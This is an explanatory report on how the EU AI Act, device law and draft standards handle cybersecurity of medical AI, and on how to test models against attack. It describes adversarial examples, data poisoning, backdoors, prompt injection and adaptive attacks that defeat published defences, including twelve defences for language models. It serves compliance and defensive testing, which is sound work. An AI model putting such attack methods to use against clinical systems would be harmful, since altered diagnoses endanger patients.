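Paragraph 4 also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on sale. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a glucose app might learn from the results of its own bad doses and so make the next ones worse.

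Paragraph 5 names five AI-specific problems:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts the pretrained components that developers build on
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

Prompt injection is not on the list, but it is probably covered because an injected instruction is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake, and the general duty applies to any interference that exploits a vulnerability.

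It is less clear whether the general duty covers a dishonest user. A dermatologist who alters photographs to deceive an insurer's AI has permission to submit them, so a lawyer could argue that the dermatologist is not an "unauthorised third party". But the list of AI-specific attacks does not restrict who the attacker is, which supports the opposite argument.

The Act's wording can also confuse engineers, because machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, while the Act puts it under cybersecurity. If a company assigns robustness to its data scientists and cybersecurity to its network specialists, each team may assume that the other is testing for adversarial examples. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues aim to close this gap between legal terms and machine-learning research.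 They conclude that the robustness and cybersecurity duties both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and they find shortcomings in how the Act sets them out.

### What "appropriate" leaves undecided

Paragraph 5 requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The law needs some flexibility because it covers both exam marking and insulin pumps.

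But the phrase does not specify which attacker a manufacturer should plan for. One company might test its chest X-ray software against an attacker who has only a similar model, while another company with similar software might assume that the attacker has stolen the model itself. Experiments by Finlayson and colleagues showed that the second test is harder to pass.

The article requires appropriate levels of both accuracy and cybersecurity, which can conflict, as they did in Jia and Liao's heart model. But it sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed or how much accuracy a manufacturer may give up to prevent them.

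The manufacturer makes these choices first. For most AI-enabled devices, a notified body (an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale) then decides whether to accept those choices. Authorities can challenge the product later, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. Companies may therefore wait years to learn whether they interpreted "appropriate" correctly.

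Article 15 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. European hospitals should therefore receive information that is often missing from the FDA's public summaries, though its usefulness will depend on how much detail manufacturers give about their tests.

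### Classifying an imaging product

*MDCG 2025-6* is guidance from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and the MDCG (2025), a group of EU governments' device experts. Under this guidance, software that marks suspected lung cancers on CT scans for a radiologist is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess it.

| Question | Answer for the CT software |
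|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Yes, because its purpose is to help diagnose disease |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, because it infers its results from the scans |
| What is its class under the MDR? | At least IIa, because doctors use its output for diagnosis, and higher if an error could cause serious harm |
| Must a notified body assess it? | Yes, as for all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III |
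| Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | Yes |

The manufacturer does not need to settle the exact device class to answer the last question, since every class from IIa upwards gives the same result. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to be high-risk for this reason. High-risk status under the AI Act does not, however, move a product into a higher device class.

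The result could change if a hospital built the same software for its own patients. The MDR lets hospitals make some devices in-house without a notified body, and the MDCG's table shows that such devices do not meet the high-risk conditions. Article 15 would therefore cover only the commercial version, even though a poisoned training set could make either version miss the same cancers.

Some health care AI, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, is high-risk without being a medical device. The EU AI Act calls for the same protections in these systems. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) puts appointment and billing tools in the lowest risk category. It would also exempt a tool that only transcribes what a doctor says, but not one that affects how clinicians interpret or prioritise medical information.

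### How the AI Act fits with device law

Under the safety requirements in Annex I of the MDR, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, which includes managing information security risks. They must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. They must also state what security measures the hospital's equipment and network need.

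The MDCG explains these duties in *MDCG 2019-16*, its guidance on device cybersecurity. Like the FDA, it links security risks to the safety assessment and recognises that excessive security can endanger patients too. It also says that manufacturers share responsibility for security with hospitals and the companies that install systems. Neither this guidance nor *MDCG 2025-6* is legally binding.

Article 15 of the AI Act specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err, so they are much harder to overlook than under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) alone. For example, an attacker could put a patch on a clinic's camera lens that is designed to make the model misread images. The MDR's rule on unauthorised access may not apply, because nobody has broken into the device. The general duty to manage risk might cover the patch, but only if the manufacturer or notified body thinks of it.

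Unlike Article 15, the MDR requires that a device's benefits to patients outweigh its remaining risks. A defence that stops most adversarial examples but makes the CT software miss more real cancers might satisfy Article 15(5) but not the MDR.

According to the MDCG, manufacturers can build the AI Act's tests and documents into their existing MDR procedures, and they need only one technical file for both laws.

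### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for stand-alone AI and by a year for AI in regulated products. It did so because the standards that companies needed and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

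| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules on which overlapping duties companies may skip |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

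Many devices will stay outside Article 15 even after August 2028. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before that date can keep selling the same product without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. CT software launched in 2027 could therefore reach new hospitals in 2031 without complying. The 2030 deadline might shorten this exemption for products intended for public hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

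The exemption could discourage security improvements. The amended text does not settle whether retraining a model is a significant design change. A manufacturer might hesitate to retrain its model to resist a new attack if doing so would bring the whole product under the Act. The MDR would still require the manufacturer to manage security risks.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a larger product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

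This does not affect the CT software, which is a medical device in its own right, but it could affect AI features inside a scanner. A model that keeps the radiation dose within safe limits is a safety component, while one that predicts when the hospital should order spare parts probably is not.

The manufacturer should assess what an attacker could do through the AI component as well as what happens when it fails. A wrong prediction about spare parts is harmless, but if the model that makes it runs on the same computer as the scanner's controls and receives data from the internet, an intruder might use the model to reach those controls. Even if the component falls outside Article 15, the MDR's security requirements apply to the whole scanner.

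### The draft standard for AI security

The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn general duties into technical detail. Manufacturers can choose other methods, but those who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282.

CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) starts with the circumstances in which a system operates, then covers its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. For each of the five problems in paragraph 5, it has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. It also has a section on threats to generative AI, including language models.

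The draft would fill some of the gaps left by the word "appropriate". Its chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and attempts by a "red team" to break the system. It includes sections on which adversarial attacks are relevant, what the tester assumes the attacker knows, and what counts as acceptable. The two imaginary X-ray companies would then at least have to address whether the attacker has the model.

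Manufacturers would still have considerable discretion. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", they can use another measure and justify it in their technical file. For example, the maker of a heart monitor might argue that it cannot use adversarial training because the loss of accuracy would harm more patients than the attacks. The argument could be correct, but a notified body would need good evidence on both harms to judge it.

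The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity and, according to the *prEN 18282* page of DIN, the German standards body, is not specific to any sector. For health software, the international standard IEC 81001-5-1 covers much of what is missing. It sets out how developers should build security into their work, from identifying threats and writing secure code to testing the product and fixing vulnerabilities after release. The table shows what each standard would cover for the CT software.

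| Weakness | Standard that mainly addresses it |
|---|---|
| An image-reading library with a known flaw | IEC 81001-5-1 |
| An update system that accepts unsigned files | IEC 81001-5-1 |
| False labels in the training scans | prEN 18282 |
| A faint pattern that makes the model miss a tumour | prEN 18282 |
| A stolen password that lets an intruder poison the training data | Both |

A company could follow IEC 81001-5-1 carefully and still release a model with a backdoor, because well-written code can still train a model on poisoned data. Following only prEN 18282 would be just as risky, since an intruder could change the displayed result without attacking the model. Neither standard determines how serious a missed cancer is, so the manufacturer also needs the safety analysis in ISO 14971.

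In early December 2026, prEN 18282 was still a draft and gave no presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment in May, and DIN (2026) accepted public comments in Germany until 15 July. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, but the presumption will begin only when the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to make up for lost time. Under a decision they call exceptional and temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), an AI standard can skip the final vote if the response to the draft is positive. They then hold any comments from that stage for the next version. Manufacturers would get a standard well before August 2028, but the first edition might contain weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

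### Hospitals and software outside device law

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services, puts duties on hospitals themselves, except most small ones. They must manage the risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and prepare backups and emergency plans. A hospital therefore has to plan for losing its CT software, however well the manufacturer has protected it. After a significant incident, hospitals must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally deliver a final report within a month. Proposed changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation after the amendments to the AI Act had become law, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

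The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software and connected products sold in the EU. It excludes medical devices because the MDR already requires their manufacturers to manage security risks. But it can cover other hospital software, such as a scheduling program that a hospital installs on its own computers. The program's maker will have to provide security updates, which no US rule specifically requires for software outside device law.

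Under the Omnibus, high-risk AI that falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its security conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Makers of exam-marking software may be able to use this route, but the exclusion means that makers of medical devices, such as CT software, must show compliance with Article 15 in another way.

### The dispute over duplicate rules

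Device manufacturers object to following both the AI Act and the MDR. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), argues that AI requirements should apply to them only through device law, to avoid overlapping obligations. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a way to do this.

Parliament wanted to move all the laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, including the MDR, to Section B. The Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to products under Section A laws. For products in Section B, AI requirements have to be written into the products' own laws instead. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, reported "no support" among its members for such a radical change. The final law moved only machinery, and it requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules that apply by 2 August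 2028.

The industry's argument about cost is reasonable. Two laws can describe the same risk in different terms, and a small company may need specialists to show that one test satisfies both. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) notes in *Medical devices* that an evaluation of the device rules had already found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Patients also lose if repeated paperwork delays a useful product.

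The safety objection is that the two laws do not cover the same dangers. According to the MDCG's guidance, device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. If medical devices had moved to Section B, manufacturers would have had no binding list of AI attacks to address until the EU added one to device law. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, welcomes simpler device rules, provided that they fully protect patient safety.

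The complaint about duplication is therefore much stronger for documents and quality procedures than for attacks on models. The Omnibus partly reflects this distinction by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission might find equivalent rules on record-keeping, but it would struggle to find an equivalent to paragraph 5 as long as the MDR does not mention data poisoning or adversarial examples.

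The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025) would amend both the MDR and the list in Annex I of the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The proposal would also make cybersecurity an explicit safety requirement for devices and require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Their reporting duties would then be closer to those in the Cyber Resilience Act.

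By 6 December 2026 the reform was not yet law, and national governments had not adopted a common position on it. They broadly welcomed the reform, but a mid-year progress report by the Council of the EU found that they needed more work to reach a common position. Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the two institutions agree to move medical devices to Section B, manufacturers will no longer have to meet Article 15 directly. Any remaining duty to defend their models against the attacks listed in that article will then depend on what the EU writes into device law, and by when.

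## Testing whether a model is robust to attack

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI to be "resilient" to attack, but a manufacturer can't test for that until it defines the word for its own product. A testable definition includes what the attacker can access, how much they may change the input, which clinical outcome the tester measures and what result counts as a pass.

### A complete requirement for a scan-reading model

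The table shows how a manufacturer might write such a requirement for imaginary software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Marks suspected cancers for a radiologist, who reads every X-ray |
| Attacker's access | Has a copy of the model and knows its defences. Can alter an X-ray on its way to the software, but not the software or its output |
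| Permitted change | Up to 4 grey levels out of 255 in each pixel value |
| Test images | One X-ray each from 200 patients with confirmed cancer and 800 without, at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Outcome measured | Cancers the software still marks, and healthy patients it still clears, after the worst attack found for each image |
| Pass threshold | With 95% confidence, it marks at least 85% of cancers and clears at least 80% of healthy patients |
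| Repeat testing | After any change to the model, its defences or the software that prepares the images |

Requiring 95% confidence makes the test harder to pass. Software that marked exactly 170 of the 200 cancers (85%) might mark a smaller share in other patients, so it would need to mark about 180 to pass.

The pass threshold should come from the safety analysis. A threshold of 85% might be acceptable if a radiologist reads every X-ray and would find many of the cancers the software missed. It would be far too low if the software decided which X-rays nobody needed to read.

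The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers the attacker's knowledge, the pass threshold and the events that trigger new tests, according to DIN's contents list.

### Measuring errors under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the same share after an attacker has altered the images. Some papers, such as *MDAPT*, call this robustness. The attack success rate is usually the share of right answers that the attack turns into wrong ones.

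Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. A tester can measure each with and without an attack. Suppose the lung cancer software produced these results.

| Measure | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked, out of 200 | 190 | 150 |
| Healthy patients cleared, out of 800 | 720 | 700 |
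| Accuracy | 91% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 87.5% |

The attack turned 60 of the 910 right answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 6.6%. But it hid 40 of the 190 cancers that the software had found, or 21%. The overall figures look much better because most of the patients are healthy. If the manufacturer had required only 80% accuracy under attack, the software would have passed.

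Missed disease and false alarms need separate limits because a missed cancer delays treatment, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. An attacker might also want either error. Someone trying to injure a patient might hide a tumour, and a dishonest clinic might want the software to report disease so that an insurer pays for treatment. A limit on missed disease alone would not be enough, since software that marked every X-ray as diseased would meet it but be useless.

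*AI in Dermato-Oncology* shows how accuracy can hide missed disease. It tested three general-purpose models on photographs of 52 skin lesions, half of them melanomas. Without any attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified every harmless lesion but missed 22 of the 26 melanomas, and its accuracy was still 58%.

Researchers also define the attack success rate in different ways. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) count every wrong answer after an attack, including those the model would have given anyway. By that definition, the success rate against the lung cancer software would be 15%, not 6.6%.

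The difference matters for Curl and colleagues' own results because the seven models they tested probably made many mistakes even on unaltered images. The models had learned from everyday photographs and had no further training on the medical tasks. The success rates of about 81% for most attacks without access to the target model may therefore be a poor measure of how well the attacks work. Curl and colleagues also found almost no relationship between an attack's success and how much it changed the image, possibly for the same reason. Their advice to report the size of the change alongside the success rate is still sound.

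The share of normal performance that a model keeps under attack can be misleading, because it doesn't show how well the model performed before the attack. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the model ABMIL kept 30% of its performance under a strong attack and ZACH-ViT kept 18%, but ABMIL started from a lower level on most datasets.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose that a tester makes 300 independent attacks on a model and none succeeds. If p is the true success rate of such attacks, the chance that all 300 fail is

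(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that 300 attacks in a row all fail drops to 5% when p is about 1%. A tester who sees 300 failures in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient provide less evidence than ten X-rays of different patients, and ten runs on the same image may provide little more than one run. In the skin lesion study, the models gave the same wrong label in 98–100% of repeated queries.

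The 1% limit also applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. If all 300 attempts used faint noise, the result sets no limit on how often a patch on the camera lens, or a method invented next year, would succeed. Even three million failed attempts with faint noise would not set one, because attackers don't pick methods at random from a tester's list.

### Adaptive testing

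An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by a tester who knows fully how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every proposed defence needs such a test, in which only the threat model restricts the attacker. It also recommends trying several attacks and counting the worst result for each image. If two attacks each mislead a model on a different 10% of images, accuracy is 90% against either attack alone but 80% against an attacker who can use both.

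An audit of malaria software shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested a model that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They had compressed the model by rounding many of its parameters so that it would fit on a portable device.

| Test of the compressed model | Accuracy |
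|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 97.9% |
| Attack calculated in one step | 68% |
| Attack refined over 20 steps | 0% |
| Attack calculated on a different model | 81% |

The uncompressed model scored only 15% against the one-step attack, so a company that ran no other test might have advertised compression as a defence. Hasan and colleagues conclude that compression had only disrupted the attacker's calculation, a problem known as gradient masking, and that the 20-step attack got round it. An accuracy of 0% means the model called every infected cell healthy and every healthy cell infected, which is much worse than guessing between the two answers.

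Even researchers who try to attack their own defences often do it badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on all 13 published defences it examined, although developers had already run adaptive tests on nearly all of them. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with 12 defences for language models. Developers had reported almost no successful attacks on most of them, but all 12 failed under adaptive testing, most of them over 90% of the time. Human testers also succeeded where a fixed set of attacks failed.

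Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack. Regulators could require every manufacturer to run the same standard attacks, which would catch weak models and make products easier to compare. But a pass would show only that the model resists those attacks, and developers could design defences specifically to pass. A regulator also needs to know how skilled the testers were and how long they spent trying to break that particular model.

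### Proving that an answer is stable

Because no list of attacks is complete, some researchers try to prove that no sufficiently small change can alter a model's answer. The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave this method a rigorous mathematical basis. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the model and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change barely affects how often each answer comes up because the noise is much larger.

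The answer is then certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = (s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

The symbols mean the following:

- R, the radius, is a limit on the total change. To find the total change, square the change to each value in the image, add up the squares and take the square root.
- s is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures its typical size.
- pA is the probability that the model gives the most common answer when it sees a noisy copy.
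- pB is the probability that it gives the second most common answer.
- z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. For example, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

With s = 0.25, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, R is 0.125 × 3.29, or about 0.41. Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads a change of size R evenly across the image shifts each value by 0.41/√150,528, or about 0.001. That is roughly a quarter of a grey level on a 0 to 255 scale, while the noise typically shifts each value by about 64 levels. The attacker could instead use all of R to change a single value by 105 levels.

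This guarantee is much too weak for the lung cancer requirement. If the software uses images of this size, changing every value by 4 grey levels adds up to a change of about 6.1, or 15 times the guaranteed radius. More noise would increase the radius if the model could still classify the images, but it also hides detail the model needs. On a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a model with 67% ordinary accuracy. For a radius of 3, the guaranteed share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing could still protect only against small attacks and reduced ordinary accuracy.

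Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large model, so the software estimates them from noisy copies, choosing a cautiously low value for pA and a high one for pB. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which limited the chance of a false guarantee to 0.1% but took 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. Sampling could not rule out new attacks in the earlier example, but it works here because the defender generates the noise, so the trials use exactly the kind of noise the claim is about. A theorem then extends the result to every change within the radius.

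A hospital could get answers much faster by using only 100 copies, but it would lose the guarantee. In one experiment this took 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could cause close votes. Patients would then get no result instead of a wrong one, and staff would need another way to read their scans.

Even a valid guarantee covers only part of what matters to a patient. It shows that small changes to the image will not change the software's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the software misses a cancer, for example, it can be guaranteed to keep missing it. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as a forged tumour or a patch on the lens, or an intruder altering the result on the screen.

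The guarantee usually doesn't cover the model's confidence either. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack can leave the model's answer unchanged while making its confidence far too high or too low. If a hospital sorts X-rays by confidence, an attacker could move a patient with cancer to the bottom of the list without changing the model's diagnosis.

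*CalCErt* estimates how far a model's confidence could drift from its true accuracy under attack. It groups predictions by confidence and sets a limit on that drift for each group. In the main tests, the limits held for 90–99% of groups when the new images resembled those used to set the limits. With a different type of model and less similar images, they held for only 23–57%. The paper calls the limits certified, but they are useful estimates rather than proofs because they sometimes fail.

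### Testing the rest of the product

Tests of a model's answers depend on assumptions about the rest of the product. One assumption behind the lung cancer requirement, for example, is that an attacker cannot change the software's output. Other kinds of tests can check these assumptions.

| Test | What the testers do | What it might find in the X-ray software | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
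| Adaptive testing | Design attacks around the model and its defences | A faint change that hides a tumour | A stolen password that gives access to the results |
| Fuzz testing | Use a program to send huge numbers of malformed files and messages | A damaged image file that crashes the software | A valid image that produces the wrong diagnosis |
| Penetration testing | Try to break into the product | A way to alter images or results | Weaknesses in the model, if the testers look only at the network |
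| Red teaming | Pursue a harmful goal by any route the rules allow | A convincing phone call to staff, followed by a change to the model | How often a particular attack would succeed |

These tests are most informative when testers share what they find. A model's robustness to attack offers little protection if penetration testers find a way to change the software's output. If they can reach only the images, the adaptive test shows how much harm an attacker could do by altering them.

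The FDA wants manufacturers to submit their assessment of each finding from their security tests. If a manufacturer postpones a fix, the agency wants to know when the fix will be released and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it.

### Limiting the change or the attacker

The lung cancer requirement limits how much each pixel can change. That change is easy to measure, and another laboratory can repeat the test. But real attackers don't have to stay within the limit, as Pal and colleagues showed with their redrawn X-rays.

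A requirement can instead describe the attacker's abilities. IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations and factories, does this with four security levels.

| Level | Whom the system should resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | People who cause a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | Deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
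| 3 | Attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

Unlike a limit on pixel changes, these levels cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. They also make it easier to match protection to danger. A hospital might accept level 2 for software that measures bone density but want level 3 for an insulin pump.

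No test can cover everything a skilled attacker might try, and two testers may disagree about what "moderate resources" means. Attackers' abilities also change. AI tools now help to find software flaws, so a product that resisted unskilled attackers in 2024 may not resist them in 2026. The standards were written for controls such as logins and encryption, so they don't specify how well a model must resist an altered scan. The part of the series that the FDA's guidance cites covers secure development and does not set these levels.

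A manufacturer can combine the two approaches by setting test conditions for each level. For the X-ray software, a level 2 attacker might have public tools and a similar model, while a level 3 attacker has the model itself. The malaria software would have kept 81% accuracy against an attacker with only a different model and none against one with full access. Manufacturers that consider full access unrealistic could reasonably test against a weaker attacker, but the result would hold only while they kept the model secret.

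### What medical benchmarks have found

Recent benchmarks show that training can make medical models much more robust, usually with some loss of ordinary accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on five kinds of medical image. It tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 4 grey levels. Under these attacks, the ordinary models scored 0.04% or less, and the adversarially trained ones scored 57–74%.

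Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered data by 2–12 percentage points. The researchers explain this loss by showing that models rely partly on faint patterns that people can't interpret and attackers can easily alter. Robust training discourages models from using these patterns, even though they contain real information. A model that learned only from them identified nine kinds of tissue with 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

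But the robust models usually did better on poor-quality images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The table shows two of the larger differences.

| Images | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue, poor quality | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retina, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retina, poor quality | 27.7% | 60.9% |

A clinic with old equipment might therefore prefer the robust model even if nobody attacks it. The evidence is limited, though, because the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and software created the defects. Mouton and colleagues also note that training an ordinary model on degraded images might narrow the gap.

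*SafeMed-R1* reports a smaller drawback for models that answer questions about medical images. It trained a general-purpose model on medical questions in two ways.

| Version of the model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary medical training | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Robust medical training | 92.8% | 82.3% |

Ordinary medical training raised accuracy by 17 points but cut accuracy under attack by 33 points. A hospital that compared only scores without attacks would have chosen the version most vulnerable to attack. The 82.3% figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers tested the model only with the type of attack used in its training and did not try adaptive attacks on its reasoning.

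Models can be trained to resist some kinds of misleading input with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary tests. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) trained medical models to resist misleading information, and they scored nearly the same as the standard versions on ordinary benchmarks. Misleading hints are a real weakness, and *Med-R2* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that medical models relied heavily on correct hints in the question to guess their answers. The *Aloe-Vision* result does not cover calculated changes to pixels. *VanillaBench* (2026) studied such changes in everyday photographs and found that robust models scored 50–84% on the unaltered images of one large benchmark, compared with 93.6% for the best ordinary model it used as a reference.

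Whether the cost is worth paying depends partly on how often attacks happen. Let c be the accuracy that robust training loses on unaltered images and g the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if the share of images under attack is greater than

c / (c + g)

For *SafeMed-R1*, c is 2.7 points and g is 56.2, so attackers would have to alter more than about one image in 22. Nobody has documented attacks on scans at close to that rate.

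An attacker could choose the patients whom an error would hurt most, or alter every scan in a hospital on the same day, so the average isn't all that matters. The case for robust training is also stronger where digital signatures can't block altered images, such as when a dishonest clinic controls the camera.

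## Keeping care safe during an attack and after it

Testing cannot rule out every successful attack, so manufacturers and hospitals also have to plan for one. Staff can safely switch off some systems as soon as they suspect an intruder, but stopping others could kill the patient. Staff need to know in advance which systems are safe to switch off, because they will probably have to act before anyone knows what the intruder has changed.

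An imaginary hospital runs two AI products on one server. A triage tool checks head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. In intensive care, an infusion controller reads patients' blood pressure and adjusts the flow of noradrenaline, a drug that keeps the pressure from collapsing. At 2 a.m. the server begins sending data to an unknown address, and nobody knows whether an intruder has altered either model.

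| Stage | Device | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Records the event and warns staff | Investigates and alerts other customers | Works out which patients may be in danger |
| Containment | Rejects commands from the server | Explains which connections staff can safely cut | Cuts those at once, and the rest when each bedside is ready |
| Reduced operation | Keeps its essential function without the server | States how long the device can run this way | Provides staff and manual procedures |
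| Recovery | Restores trusted software and settings | Finds the cause and supplies a tested fix | Preserves evidence and reviews affected patients |
| Return to service | Displays its software version and passes an alarm test | Confirms that the fix removes the cause | Authorises the restart and watches for problems |

### Detecting an intruder without stopping treatment

The FDA recommends that devices record events such as login attempts, changed settings and messages to unknown addresses, and that they store the record elsewhere. An intruder who controls the server can erase a record kept only there.

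These records can reveal a break-in without showing what happened to patients. If the intruder uses a stolen password to feed the controller falsely low pressure readings, the log may look normal. A nurse might be the first to notice, because a cuff on the patient's arm gives a much higher pressure than the controller displays. So the hospital's security team needs to hear about odd clinical readings as well as odd network traffic.

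A suspicious event should not automatically stop an infusion pump. The FDA advises manufacturers to weigh the benefits and risks before they let a security response change how a device works. In a hospital with 500 pumps in constant use, one false security alarm per pump per year would interrupt more than one patient's infusion a day, on average, if every alarm stopped the pump.

### Containing the intruder

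The simulation by Patel and colleagues also tested ways to contain an intruder. It divides the 100 technologies into five groups, each supporting a function such as imaging or medication. The intruder compromises some technologies at the start, then has three rounds to spread along the links between them. Links between groups are about four times as likely in the connected design as in the segmented design, which has few of them.

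The researchers calculated two scores and averaged each over 100 runs. Cyber exposure adds up the compromised technologies, giving more weight to critical ones and to those with powerful access rights. Clinical impact adds up only those whose clinical function fails, weighted by their importance to care.

| Change in the simulation | Cyber exposure | Clinical impact |
|---|---|---|
| Segmented design to connected design | 14.5 to 22.6 (up 56.3%) | 2.6 to 3.8 (up 47.5%) |
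| No protection to prevention plus containment | 32.3 to 12.9 (down 60.1%) | 5.7 to 2.1 (down 63.2%) |
| Care depends slightly on the technology to care depends on it fully | 25.5 in both cases | 1.0 to 7.6 |
| Immediate isolation to isolation two rounds later | 19.7 to 24.9 (up 26%) | 3.4 to 4.2 (up 24%) |

Prevention alone reduced exposure by 32.7% and containment alone by 25.2%, so a hospital that relied on only one would miss much of the benefit of using both.

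None of these figures comes from a real hospital, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that all the parameters are assumptions. Five of the six authors work for MediTechSafe, a health care security vendor. In the equations, extra links give the intruder more routes and containment slows the spread, so the direction of the results is expected. Their size depends partly on the particular networks generated. When the researchers generated 20 new networks for each design, exposure in the connected design was about 46% higher instead of 56.3%.

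The rise in clinical impact at constant exposure also follows largely from the formulas. The exposure score leaves out how much care depends on each technology, so it could not change. The impact score multiplies by that dependence, so raising dependence from 0.2 to 1 makes every failure count five times as much. The rest of the rise comes from an assumption that dependence makes failures more likely. Two equally exposed computers can still differ in clinical impact, for example when one prints parking permits and the other controls infusions. Hospitals can easily overlook this difference.

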